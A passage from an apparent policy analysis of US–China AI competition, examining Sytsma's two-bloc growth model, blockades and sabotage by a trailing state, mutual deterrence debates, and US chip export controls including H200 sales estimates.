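The revenue figures don't measure how far American deployment is ahead of Chinese deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic sell abroad, so part of their income comes from use in other economies. Developers who give away open-weight models earn little from people who run them on their own machines, so comparing revenue would understate how widely Chinese AI is used.

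### Whether AI income pays for more hardware

The AI revenue that could feed the hardware reinvestment loop has grown faster each year. Epoch AI puts the two companies' combined revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026, and so far in 2026 it has grown at a rate of 7.5 times a year. It is still small compared with a national economy. If American output is about $30 trillion, revenue of $105 billion is about a third of 1 percent of it, near the bottom of Sytsma's range for spending on AI infrastructure. Neither Epoch nor Sytsma makes this comparison.

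In Sytsma's loop, income pays for more hardware, but investors currently provide most of that money. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend much more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Companies can therefore buy hardware years before they earn the income to justify it, but their spending could also collapse if investors lost confidence, even if the AI were as good as before. A follower could also buy hardware without first matching the leader's income if its investors or government were willing to pay.

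The same paper shows that reinvestment could make AI progress accelerate in a self-sustaining way even if research alone could not. At the measured response, each ECI point gained yields about 0.6 of another point through research, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. If they did this through training compute alone, each point would have to bring a company roughly 6 percent more revenue to spend on chips (this calculation and the next are not in the paper). AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year while the ECI has risen by about 15 points a year, so revenue has grown by about 7 percent per point.

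On these numbers, the loop may already be near its threshold for a single company. But the calculation counts all revenue growth as the result of better models, when some of it must come from customers who are only now adopting older abilities. It also holds the price the company pays for chips constant. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

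In Sytsma's model, such scarcity can also entrench a lead. Whether it is doing so depends on the hardware gap between the United States and China. By Segal's figures, US cluster performance was five times China's in May 2025. That is a large lead, but the figures don't show whether it is growing.

### The regime that fits best

The stable gap fits these measurements best of Sytsma's four archetypes. Progress has sped up since 2024, so the scaling wall is hard to defend. The research loop appears too weak to sustain an acceleration, let alone to keep one country ahead while others copy its work. Followers reproduce published capabilities within months, and hardware limits how fast anyone can deploy AI.

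The preference is weak because it rests mostly on a lack of evidence for the alternatives. No one has measured how much AI improves through use, and the published lags are single estimates that do not show whether the follower is falling further behind. The best evidence on automated research comes from one company, which withheld most of the supporting data. It suggests a speed-up that began only about a year ago. If a feedback loop had just become strong enough to widen the gap between countries, these figures would look much the same.

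## Blockades imposed by the state that is behind

A follower that saw the leader's advantage starting to compound could try to stop that by withholding something the leader needs. In Sytsma's simulations, this often works against a lead built on hardware but seldom against an intelligence explosion. Both results depend on how much pressure the follower can apply, which Sytsma had to assume. If China is the follower, its main sources of pressure are refined materials, its proximity to Taiwan, and sabotage.

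### Two simulated packages

Sytsma restarted each run that ends in a hundredfold gap, beginning when the leader's income first reached five times the follower's. The follower then imposes one of two packages of measures and keeps it until year 20.

Full-stack denial targets the leader's capability and hardware through tight controls on advanced compute and restrictions on the supply chains and construction that turn income into more machines. Ecosystem containment targets the leader's markets through common standards, procurement rules, trusted-vendor policies and limits on platform access, all meant to stop its AI from spreading through allied and third countries. The model represents each package only as a set of changes to its coefficients. The table gives the medium version of each.

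| Coefficient | Full-stack denial | Ecosystem containment |
|---|---|---|
| *β*, capability gained from wider deployment | × 0.8 | × 0.9 |
| *ρ*, deployment gained from better capability | No change | × 0.8 |
| *μ*, hardware gained from higher income | × 0.8 | No change |
| *τ*, strength of the hardware throttle | × 1.4 | No change |
| λx, growth or decay of the capability gap | − 0.04 | No change |
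| λz, decay of the deployment gap | No change | − 0.02 |
| λh, decay of the hardware gap | − 0.02 | No change |

The weak versions make each change half as large, and the strong versions make it one and a half times as large. Strong denial therefore multiplies *β* and *μ* by 0.7 and lowers λx by 0.06.

The simulation's assumptions favor the follower. Imposing a blockade does the follower no harm, and the leader neither retaliates nor finds other suppliers. The follower also never acts against a lead that would have stayed small, because Sytsma tested the packages only on runs already known to end in a hundredfold gap.

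### What the packages achieve

Each cell in this table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that the package avoids by year 20. The figure in brackets is the average delay, in years, among runs that still reach a hundredfold gap.

| Runs | Package | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3.0 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.9) | 11.5 (1.3) |
| With an intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) | 0.8 (0.1) |
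| Without one | Full-stack denial | 30.1 (2.6) | 67.5 (4.9) | 92.8 (6.9) |
| Without one | Ecosystem containment | 9.6 (0.4) | 14.5 (0.8) | 19.3 (1.3) |

The lower half of the table is based on very few runs. Sytsma counts 82 cases of a hundredfold gap without an explosion, although the percentages fit 83. With so few cases, chance could move the figure for medium denial by about ten percentage points in either direction. The delay of 6.9 years under strong denial is an average over six runs, and it leaves out every run that the blockade delayed past year 20. (These checks are not Sytsma's.) The differences between 67.5 and 6.2 percent and between denial and containment are far too large to be due to chance.

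### How denial weakens the hardware loop

The deployment flywheel example shows why denial is so effective without an explosion. In that example, once hardware is the binding constraint, the reinvestment loop keeps widening the gap as long as *βμ* is larger than λx(λh + *μ*). Denial lowers *βμ* and raises λx(λh + *μ*). The results below assume fast capital and are calculated from Sytsma's equations, not taken from the RAND report.

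| Denial | *βμ* | λx(λh + *μ*) | Yearly growth of the gap | Years from a fivefold to a hundredfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.15 | 7 |
| Weak | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Medium | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 19 |
| Strong | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 180 |

Denial works by acting on several links of one loop at once, and no single change lowers the growth rate much. Cutting *μ* by a fifth lowers it from 0.15 to 0.11, cutting *β* by a fifth lowers it to 0.12, and each of the changes to λx and λh lowers it to about 0.14. The tighter throttle has no effect, because learning and income already depend on the hardware gap rather than on how much AI the leader would like to deploy.

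Containment fails for the same reason. Two of its three changes, to *ρ* and λz, act on the deployment equation, which is no longer part of the loop. Only the cut in *β* still matters, and even with that cut, the gap grows at 0.14 a year.

Even strong denial does not quite make the gap shrink in this example. The leader becomes five times as rich after about six years. Under medium denial it would be roughly 30 times as rich by year 20, which counts as a success because the gap is below a hundredfold, even though it is still widening. Some of the successes in Sytsma's results are presumably like this. However, 60 percent of the medium-denial runs without an explosion end with a gap below fiftyfold, so most of the successes are not narrow.

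### Whether an explosion is really out of reach

Sytsma attributes the poor results against an explosion to the model's structure, in which measures against deployment or hardware can slow the growth of the income gap but cannot turn a positive λx negative.

That is correct, but full-stack denial also lowers λx directly, and the result depends on the size of the reduction. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, but an explosion may have a λx of up to 0.5. Weak denial would bring 4 percent of the explosive values that Sytsma draws below zero, medium denial 8 percent and strong denial 12 percent. They would prevent 3.0, 6.2 and 11.5 percent of hundredfold gaps, respectively.

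The delays fit the same explanation. A gap that grows at 0.25 a year, the middle of the explosive range, takes 4.2 years to go from a fivefold to a hundredfold lead. Reducing that rate by 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06 adds 0.4, 0.8 or 1.3 years, close to the simulated delays of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3 years. Sytsma makes neither comparison. The fit must be partly luck, since denial also weakens the other loops and the weakest explosions produce fewer hundredfold gaps to avoid. Still, Sytsma gives no evidence for choosing 0.04 over any other number, and explosions would have been much easier to stop in a simulation that allowed the follower to lower λx by 0.2.

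A follower may do more to prevent an explosion by stealing from the leader than by withholding things from it. In the calculation behind the upper limit of λx, the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed despite being copied. If better espionage or faster imitation halved that share, a λx of 0.5 would fall to 0.25, a drop six times as large as the change in medium denial (this calculation is not Sytsma's). A shortage of chips might also slow the leader's research, but the model leaves out this effect.

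The overall value of denial also depends on how likely an explosion is. In Sytsma's sample, medium denial avoids about 9 percent of all hundredfold gaps, because almost all of them involve an explosion. If an explosion has a weight of 10 percent instead of 62.5 percent, medium denial avoids about 30 percent of these gaps. Strong denial avoids 15 percent in the sample and 43 percent with the lower weight. These shares of simulation runs are this reference's own calculations.

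### The case for acting early

Sytsma also varied the size of the lead at which the follower acts. Strong denial that begins early prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involve an explosion, roughly twice the share it prevents when it begins at a fivefold lead. Without an explosion, weak and medium denial also work better when they start early, but strong denial works about equally well at any of the earlier starting points.

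Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than intensity, whichever feedback drives the gap. That is a fair reading of the explosions but not of the other runs. In those, moving from weak to strong denial without changing the timing raises the share avoided from 30 to 93 percent, and starting strong denial early adds little.

Sytsma argues for acting early because a small gap leaves room to shift the competition onto another path, while a large one may not. But in these equations, the size of the lead doesn't affect whether a given package reverses the growth of the gap. Acting early helps only because it gives the blockade more years to slow the leader. In an example that is not Sytsma's, with a gap growing at 0.25 a year, strong denial delays the hundredfold lead by 2.4 years if it starts when the leader is twice as rich, and by 1.3 years if it starts when the leader is five times as rich.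 Early action would help much more if large gaps were harder to close than small ones, as they are under the logistic rule that Benhabib and Spiegel found to fit the data better.

A follower that acts when the lead is twofold also knows less than one that waits. It may not be able to tell whether the lead will fade or compound, or whether it is seeing an explosion or a hardware loop, and a wrong guess could lead to years of needless trade conflict. Sytsma accepts that waiting has some value but expects the harm from delay to grow faster and faster.

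The trigger is also harder to apply to real countries than it looks, because the model compares income per person. American output per person is already some five times China's, based on Davidson's shares of world output and populations of about 340 million for the US and 1.4 billion for China (this calculation is neither Davidson's nor Sytsma's). That gap has little to do with AI, so a follower can't infer from an income gap alone that AI is driving it. The same figures make it more plausible that a follower could resist, since a country with a fifth of the leader's income per person may still have an economy almost as large.

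### What China can withhold

China's controls on materials come closest today to a blockade by the state that is behind. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that this requirement never lapsed. China has paused only the wider rules of October 2025, which cover five more rare earths and some processing equipment. Those rules would also apply to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules apply to chips made abroad with American technology.

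In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. Observers mostly saw the ban as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology. China has suspended it until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China still applies its general licensing requirements and still bans sales to American military users or for military purposes.

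In Sytsma's model, such controls would mostly reduce *μ*, because each dollar of the leader's income would buy less hardware. Medium denial cuts *μ* by a fifth, as a 25 percent rise in hardware prices would. If the follower could reduce only *μ*, it would have to make hardware about 2.75 times as expensive to stop the gap growing in the flywheel example.

Higher material prices could hardly do that. If a metal makes up a thousandth of the cost of a data centre, its price would have to rise about 250-fold to add 25 percent to the total. (The cost share is invented, and none of these calculations is Sytsma's.) The threat comes from shortages, because a manufacturer that can't get a small but indispensable input can't finish the product at any price, at least until it finds a substitute. A shortage of the magnet metals might also affect robots, which are full of electric motors, more than the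 chips that train models. In that case, it would slow AI research less than the physical expansion on which Davidson's argument depends.

This kind of blockade weakens over time. In the simulation, the follower keeps its measures in place until year 20 and the leader does not adapt. In reality, shortages raise prices, which fund new mines and refineries, and American officials are already urging other large economies to reduce their reliance on Chinese minerals. If medium denial held for three years in the flywheel example and the leader then found other suppliers, the hundredfold gap would arrive about two years late (again, not Sytsma's calculation). China has so far extended the pauses in its controls by two months at a time, in step with a trade truce that ends on 10 January 2027. This suggests that it wants concessions, since switching controls on and off would do little to hold down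 a rival's growth for a decade.

China also could not carry out every part of full-stack denial with materials alone. It does not control the design of the leader's chips, and it cannot stop American developers from learning from their customers at home. It could keep American AI out of China, but that would reduce *β* only to the extent that American developers would have learned things from Chinese users that they could not learn from others.

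### A blockade of Taiwan

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Taiwan is central to AI chip production. China could withhold chips from the United States by closing the sea and air routes to the island, which controls on Chinese materials cannot do directly.

The effect on the gap would depend on which side relied more on Taiwan. Suppose that the leader has five times the follower's computing power, as the United States had in May 2025 by Segal's figures. Suppose also that in a normal year the leader would double its stock of chips and the follower would increase its own by half. The table shows the ratio after a blockade of one year. (All the growth rates and shares are invented for illustration.)

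| Share of new chips that come from Taiwan | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Ratio after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blockade | 100% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Leader 90%, follower 30% | 10% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Leader 90%, follower 90% | 10% | 5% | 5.2 |

If only the leader depends on the island, the blockade reverses the trend. If both sides do, it mainly freezes the ratio, and both end up with far less computing power than they would have had.

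American export controls leave China with less to lose from a blockade of Taiwan, because they keep the best Taiwanese chips from Chinese buyers. But Chinese companies rent time on such chips in Southeast Asia, and a blockade would cut off the supply of new ones there too.

The effect would build gradually, because chips already in data centres would keep working, but it might last a long time. Based on the building times Sytsma cites, a leader that began replacing Taiwanese plants on the first day of the disruption would wait years for each new one. A leader that expected it would start earlier, so China's leverage shrinks as chip plants open elsewhere.

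A blockade would harm the follower much more than refusing export licences would. Ships supplying Chinese factories also use the waters around Taiwan, and other countries could respond with sanctions or force. Sytsma's model includes none of these harms. If the follower lost the same share of its income as the leader, it would not catch up, and if it lost a larger share, it would fall further behind.

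### Sabotage and mutual deterrence

A state that is behind might sabotage the leader's AI projects if it cannot withhold something the leader needs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will tend to do this even if they can. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could interfere covertly with training runs, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. Since every state could foresee this, none would make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

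The argument assumes that superintelligence leads to world domination, a premise Wildeford spells out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A trailing state that expected only to become relatively poorer would have much less reason to risk a war.

Sabotage differs from a blockade in the model because it changes the size of a gap and leaves the feedback alone. Suppose that saboteurs destroyed half of the leader's hardware when its income had reached five times the follower's. In the flywheel example, the leader has only about 1.6 times the follower's hardware at that point, so it would suddenly have less, and it would need about 14 years to regain its fivefold lead. This overstates the damage, because the example allows hardware to recover only slowly, while Sytsma cites building times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. If the leader retaliated by destroying half of the follower's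 hardware, the hardware gap would return to exactly what it had been. (None of these calculations is Sytsma's.)

But deterrence can be useful without changing the ratio. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that deterrence slows both sides, whereas a state in a race tries to slow its rival and speed up its own work. Slowing both sides could suit a follower better than any blockade, because it leaves more time for the leader's discoveries to spread.

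In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that a threat to strike a rival's AI sites would be believed. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The threat might also encourage a state to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before its rivals struck, it could prevent them from striking at all.

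Rivals must also be able to see the progress they are meant to deter. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing another country's progress is harder than the proposal suggests. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, which hides their latest progress from rivals, and there is no agreed level of capability at which to attack. A fivefold lead in income would be much easier to see, but by then an explosion would be well under way.

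The stability objection is partly a reply to the credibility objection. If sabotage became easy, it might also become more tempting in a crisis. If instead developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and spies, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile attacks, which *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable. Mazarr expects both sides to watch each other with near paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous signs.

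*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to show why nuclear deterrence was steadier. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, *I* the cost of acting and *V* the value of winning. A strike is worthwhile only if

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*.

If *D* is 100, *I* is negligible and a strike has a one in ten chance of success, winning would have to be worth more than 900. The formula assumes that a state which waits will survive. But according to the same paper, the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence is dominated completely and has no second strike. Suppose waiting costs the follower 90. The threshold then falls from 900 to zero, so any gain from winning, however small, would justify a strike. (The numbers and the added cost of waiting are not in the paper.) This makes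 the follower's threat more credible than Mazarr allows, but it also makes war more likely. The paper's contrast with nuclear deterrence applies fully only after one side has won the race. A state that bombed data centres before then would still face an enemy with its nuclear weapons intact.

Mazarr also argues that superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps and arrive unevenly across fields, so no state will face a single decisive moment when it must clearly choose between striking and submitting. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States protect its data centres by dispersing, hardening and duplicating them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours a more resilient AI ecosystem over winning the race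 or restricting its pace.

Gradual progress would weaken the case for sabotage without making the follower safe. In Sytsma's runs without an explosion, the leader typically needs about 14.5 years to get a hundred times as rich, and nothing that happens in those years would obviously justify an attack. A better-protected leader would also be harder to stop if its lead turned out to be compounding. To accept that protection, a follower would have to trust the leader's promise not to use its advantage, which is much harder to verify than a data centre's physical defences.

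## Export controls imposed by the state that is ahead

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and imposes most of the AI export controls now in force. Sytsma simulated only a follower's blockades, but the same equations can represent a leader's controls, which act on the follower's side of each gap. Results below from those equations are this reference's own calculations.

### Controls in the two-bloc model

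When the leader first stops selling chips, the follower loses planned purchases, which adds to the leader's hardware head start (*ψ*). If the controls last, they also slow the follower's catch-up, which moves λh closer to zero. Both changes widen the hardware gap, which loosens the limit on the leader's deployment relative to the follower's.

Export controls can turn a shrinking gap into a growing one just by slowing the catch-up in hardware. In the stable gap archetype, hardware is the binding constraint, λx is −0.15, *β* is 0.2 and *μ* is 0.05. With fast capital, the lead grows if *βμ*, which is 0.010 here, is larger than λx(λh + *μ*). Without controls, λh is −0.15 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap shrinks by about 2 percent a year. If controls moved λh to −0.10, the right side would fall to 0.0075 and the gap would grow by about 1 percent a year. The tipping point is a λh of about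 −0.117. With no other forces at work, a hardware gap would halve in 4.6 years without controls, 5.9 years at the tipping point and 6.9 years with controls.

A growing gap is a decisive economic advantage by Sytsma's definition, but at 1 percent a year it takes about 60 years to double. Over 20 years, a single large loss of chips would matter more. Every case in the table starts with gaps of 0.25 in capability, deployment and hardware, except that the hardware gap starts at 1.0 in the last row because the controls have deprived the follower of slightly more than half of its hardware.

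| Case | Income ratio at the start | Income ratio after 20 years | Yearly change in the gap by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 1.65 | 1.4 | −2% |
| Permanently slower catching up (λh = −0.10) | 1.65 | 2.0 | +1% |
| One-time loss of hardware | 1.65 | 2.4 | −2% |

After the one-time loss, the hardware constraint stays slack for about five years. During that time it does not limit the feedback loop from deployment, and the leader's capability lead rises from 28 to 54 percent. Once the deployment gap overtakes the hardware gap, the constraint binds again and the lead eventually fades. The equations probably understate the harm to the follower, because in them a loss of chips does not lower its income at all while the constraint is slack.

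Neither kind of control comes close to producing a hundredfold gap from this starting point. But controls can make a gap that is already compounding grow faster. In the deployment flywheel example, changing λh from −0.20 to −0.15 brings the hundredfold gap forward from about year 13 to year 11.

### Effects that could cancel the controls

Near the tipping point, small side effects can undo what the controls achieve. In the stable gap example with controls, the gap would stop growing if *μ* fell from 0.05 to 0.043, or if λx fell from −0.15 to −0.20. Lost sales could lower *μ*, because the leader's chipmakers would have less to reinvest. More efficient Chinese research could lower λx.

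The lost sales are large for Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the company earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a report that restrictions would cost it $8 billion in a single quarter. But for lost sales to cancel the effect of the controls in the example, the whole American bloc would have to reinvest 14 percent less of its income gap, and Nvidia can sell many of the blocked chips elsewhere. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, points out that older chips for China and newer chips for American customers compete for the same memory and packaging, so when those are scarce, a refused sale may even increase American supply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a study of thirty firms that found no harm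 to innovation.

Scarcity may push Chinese developers to become more efficient. According to an argument from the Brookings Institution, also cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress for this reason. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the adaptations: chips designed to stay within the export limits, models that need less computing power, and better software. To cancel the effect of the controls in the example, these gains would have to shorten the capability gap's halving time from 4.6 years to 3.5. However, Chinese developers have published many of their efficient methods, which American developers can use too, and methods that help both sides equally don't change the gap.

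Controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to switch to domestic chips, which would move λh back down. According to a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, such substitution makes controls less effective as a long-term barrier. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing will secure customers for domestic chipmakers whatever Washington does, by restricting foreign chips and telling firms what to buy. On that view, American sales add to China's computing power and do little to slow its chip industry. The disagreement matters less while China lacks the equipment to meet its own demand. If Washington controlled chips but not the equipment to make them, Chinese factories could expand to meet that demand, and the controls might speed the closure they were meant to delay.

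Finally, some chips get past the controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls assume officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent power or pooling weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that controls create an incentive to smuggle. China may gain more computing power by renting it abroad than by smuggling chips. If a quarter of China's capacity is rented abroad, as the Institute for Progress estimate cited earlier allows, losing it would increase a fivefold American lead to nearly sevenfold. The American rule of November 2026 targets this route, but it covers only new shipments, so chips already in foreign data centres keep running.

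No one has measured λh or λx precisely enough to tell which side of the tipping point the United States and China are on. The calculation shows only that a moderate slowdown in hardware catch-up could matter, and that moderate side effects could offset it.

### A delay or a lasting gap

Davidson sees allied chip controls as the most likely route to outgrowing rivals, but he writes in the Forethought essay that restricting access to AGI itself could also be enough. That would block more diffusion than chip controls alone. However, he expects that a ban on selling AI services abroad would massively cut AI companies' revenue and risk sending their customers to Chinese competitors.

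In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to apply for licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. In Sytsma's terms, the US, as the leader, had reduced its own deployment and the income and experience that come from it.

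Even a perfectly enforced export control may only delay a rival. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls can keep a rival behind permanently only on measures that have no maximum. On measures with a maximum, the rival catches up as long as better hardware and algorithms keep raising its effective compute exponentially. Effective compute, *C*, is raw training compute multiplied by those improvements.

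Having no upper limit is not quite enough for a lasting gap, because a measure can rise forever and still converge if it rises very slowly. Fogelson and colleagues put the boundary at ln(ln *C*). Suppose the leader's effective compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's twofold. In the long run, ln *C* is twice as large for the leader, so ln(ln *C*) differs by ln 2, or about 0.7, and the gap stays there. On a measure that grows faster than this, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap keeps widening. (The growth rates are invented.)

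A delay can still be long. Suppose both sides start level, and effective compute then grows tenfold a year for the leader and threefold for the follower. The follower needs 2.1 times as long to reach any given level. It would reach a capability that takes the leader two years after 4.2 years, and one that takes the leader five years after 10.5. The delay lengthens with each harder capability. If instead the controls cost the follower nine tenths of its compute once, and both sides then grew tenfold a year, the delay would stay at one year. (This example is not from Fogelson and colleagues.)

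The usual reasons for export controls differ in whether the advantage at stake has a ceiling. A government may want to keep a rival from gaining a dangerous ability, such as reliably reproducing a software vulnerability. Once the rival passes the threshold for that ability, further American progress may not restore the advantage. National income has no such ceiling, so an income gap could last, but only if better AI keeps producing more income. Fogelson and colleagues note that if revenue stops growing fast enough to pay for larger models, the leading developers' compute advantage may shrink.

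### How much computing power chip sales would transfer

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, which is one generation older than Nvidia's newest, Blackwell. Two research groups estimated how the sales would affect each country's share of computing power.

The Institute for Progress estimated how much AI computing power chipmakers would produce in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much as China. The range depends on whether developers can use FP4, a way of calculating with 4-bit numbers. FP4 triples the speed of the best Blackwell chip, but the H200 does not support it. With unlimited H200 sales to China, the American advantage would fall to between 1.3 and 4.0 times without FP4, and between 2.1 and 6.7 times with it.

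These estimates assume that Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have on Blackwell chips, although the money would buy only 70 percent as much computing power. They also assume up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some smuggling of Blackwells. In some scenarios Nvidia cannot expand production, so chips for China displace chips for the United States. China's own output is 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026.

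The figures cover one year's new chips, so the ratio of all installed chips would change less. Suppose that the United States started with five times China's computing power, as in May 2025 by Segal's figures, and doubled its stock in a year. Without exports, the ratio would rise to between 8 and 9. With unlimited sales, it would end up between 2 and 5.7, depending on demand and FP4. (This calculation is not the institute's.)

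The Council on Foreign Relations assumed a fixed number of chips instead: 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. It estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, twice the median assumption. The H200s would amount to 9 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3 percent in 2027.

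| | Ratio of new computing power, 2026 | Ratio of new computing power, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No H200 sales | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| 3 million, then 4.5 million H200s | 7 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

The ratios in the table are not the council's. They divide Nvidia's output outside China by Huawei's output plus the H200s, and they count all of Nvidia's customers outside China as one side. The advantage recovers in 2027 because the percentages imply that Nvidia's total output grows about 4.5-fold in a year, a figure that depends on the company's plans for future chips.

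Quantity therefore matters at least as much as chip quality. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Washington could sell limited numbers without giving up its overall compute advantage, but that allowing millions would risk upending the race. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, to maintain a fixed, favourable compute ratio instead of the largest possible one. Fixing the ratio also requires a limit on numbers, because buyers can combine weaker chips. On the council's more generous assumptions about Huawei, a ten-to-one ratio in 2026 would leave room for about 1.8 million H200s. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million.

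A fixed hardware ratio can also produce a large income gap between countries. In Sytsma's stable gap archetype, the lead fades because the hardware gap closes. If policy instead kept the hardware gap constant for 20 years, and capability and deployment started with gaps of 0.25, a hardware ratio of two to one would make the leader about 5 times as rich per person as the follower. A ratio of five to one would make it about 31 times as rich, and ten to one slightly more than 100 times.

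Those numbers apply only if AI can do all work and the follower takes years to copy the leader's methods. The United States already has a large lead in chips, and this has had no such effect on incomes. If halving a model's errors takes 90 times the training compute, a follower with one twenty-fifth of the leader's training compute would make only about 1.6 times as many errors, and one with a seventh would make about 1.35 times as many (Fogelson and colleagues do not make this calculation). That rule leaves out the chips developers need for experiments and for serving users, where a shortage may hurt more.

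### What governments have allowed and what companies have made

American policy has both tightened and loosened since 2022.

| Date | American action |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| 2023 and 2024 | Tightens the rules, and in December 2024 adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted chip exports to much of the world |
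| November 2025 | Refuses to let Nvidia sell China a version of its Blackwell chip |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow H200 sales |
| January 2026 | Begins to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| June 2026 | Requires licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for chips bound for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies on a large scale |

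The H200 has about nine times the processing power that the ordinary export threshold permits, so the December 2025 change was large. The controls on chipmaking equipment were not loosened to a comparable degree. They keep China's chip factories from buying equipment such as ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines, and China also may not use foreign factories to make advanced AI chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China's main chipmaker, SMIC, was therefore stuck with a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for an AI chip released in 2020.

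Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it was short of memory. Nvidia expected to make 4 to 5 million chips, each much more powerful. SemiAnalysis also forecast that SMIC's production of dies for Huawei would rise about 2.75-fold during 2026.

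Some of Huawei's chips may not be evidence of Chinese manufacturing, because the council reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Even at two dies per chip, the dies from this single failure of enforcement would be enough for more than three years of production at the highest rate estimated for 2025.

Huawei's own plans suggest that the equipment controls hurt the company. The chips it planned for 2026 have less processing power than its best chip of 2025, and Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until the end of 2027. These projections date from 2025 and do not show how many chips Huawei made in 2026.

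The forecasts of demand have been less accurate. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s, noting that Beijing had not restricted them. Beijing later restricted them, and the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 are only a fifth of the number in the council's scenario for the year. If China admitted them all, the ratio of new computing power would be about 17 to 1 instead of 7 to 1 (again, not the council's calculation).

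The council had called China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". The later restrictions make that explanation less convincing, though Beijing might still be bargaining for better chips. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a real disagreement inside China. One camp sees computing power as the greatest barrier to Chinese AI and so wants to buy the best chips available, while others would rather rely on domestic chips.

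### Machine tools and encryption

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which lasted from 1950 to 1994. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which IBM had announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling their successors, and the Soviet Union never caught up in computing. COCOM did not stop every sale, and in the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied the Soviet Union with milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers.

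COCOM shows that allies can keep up controls for decades and that a copied design may be obsolete by the time it is produced. It is weaker evidence that controls cause a lag, because Soviet firms had little incentive to innovate and were slow to use the technology they had. Chinese chip designers face competition and have customers who want every chip they can get. China also has a huge electronics industry that already sells to the world, which the Soviet Union lacked.

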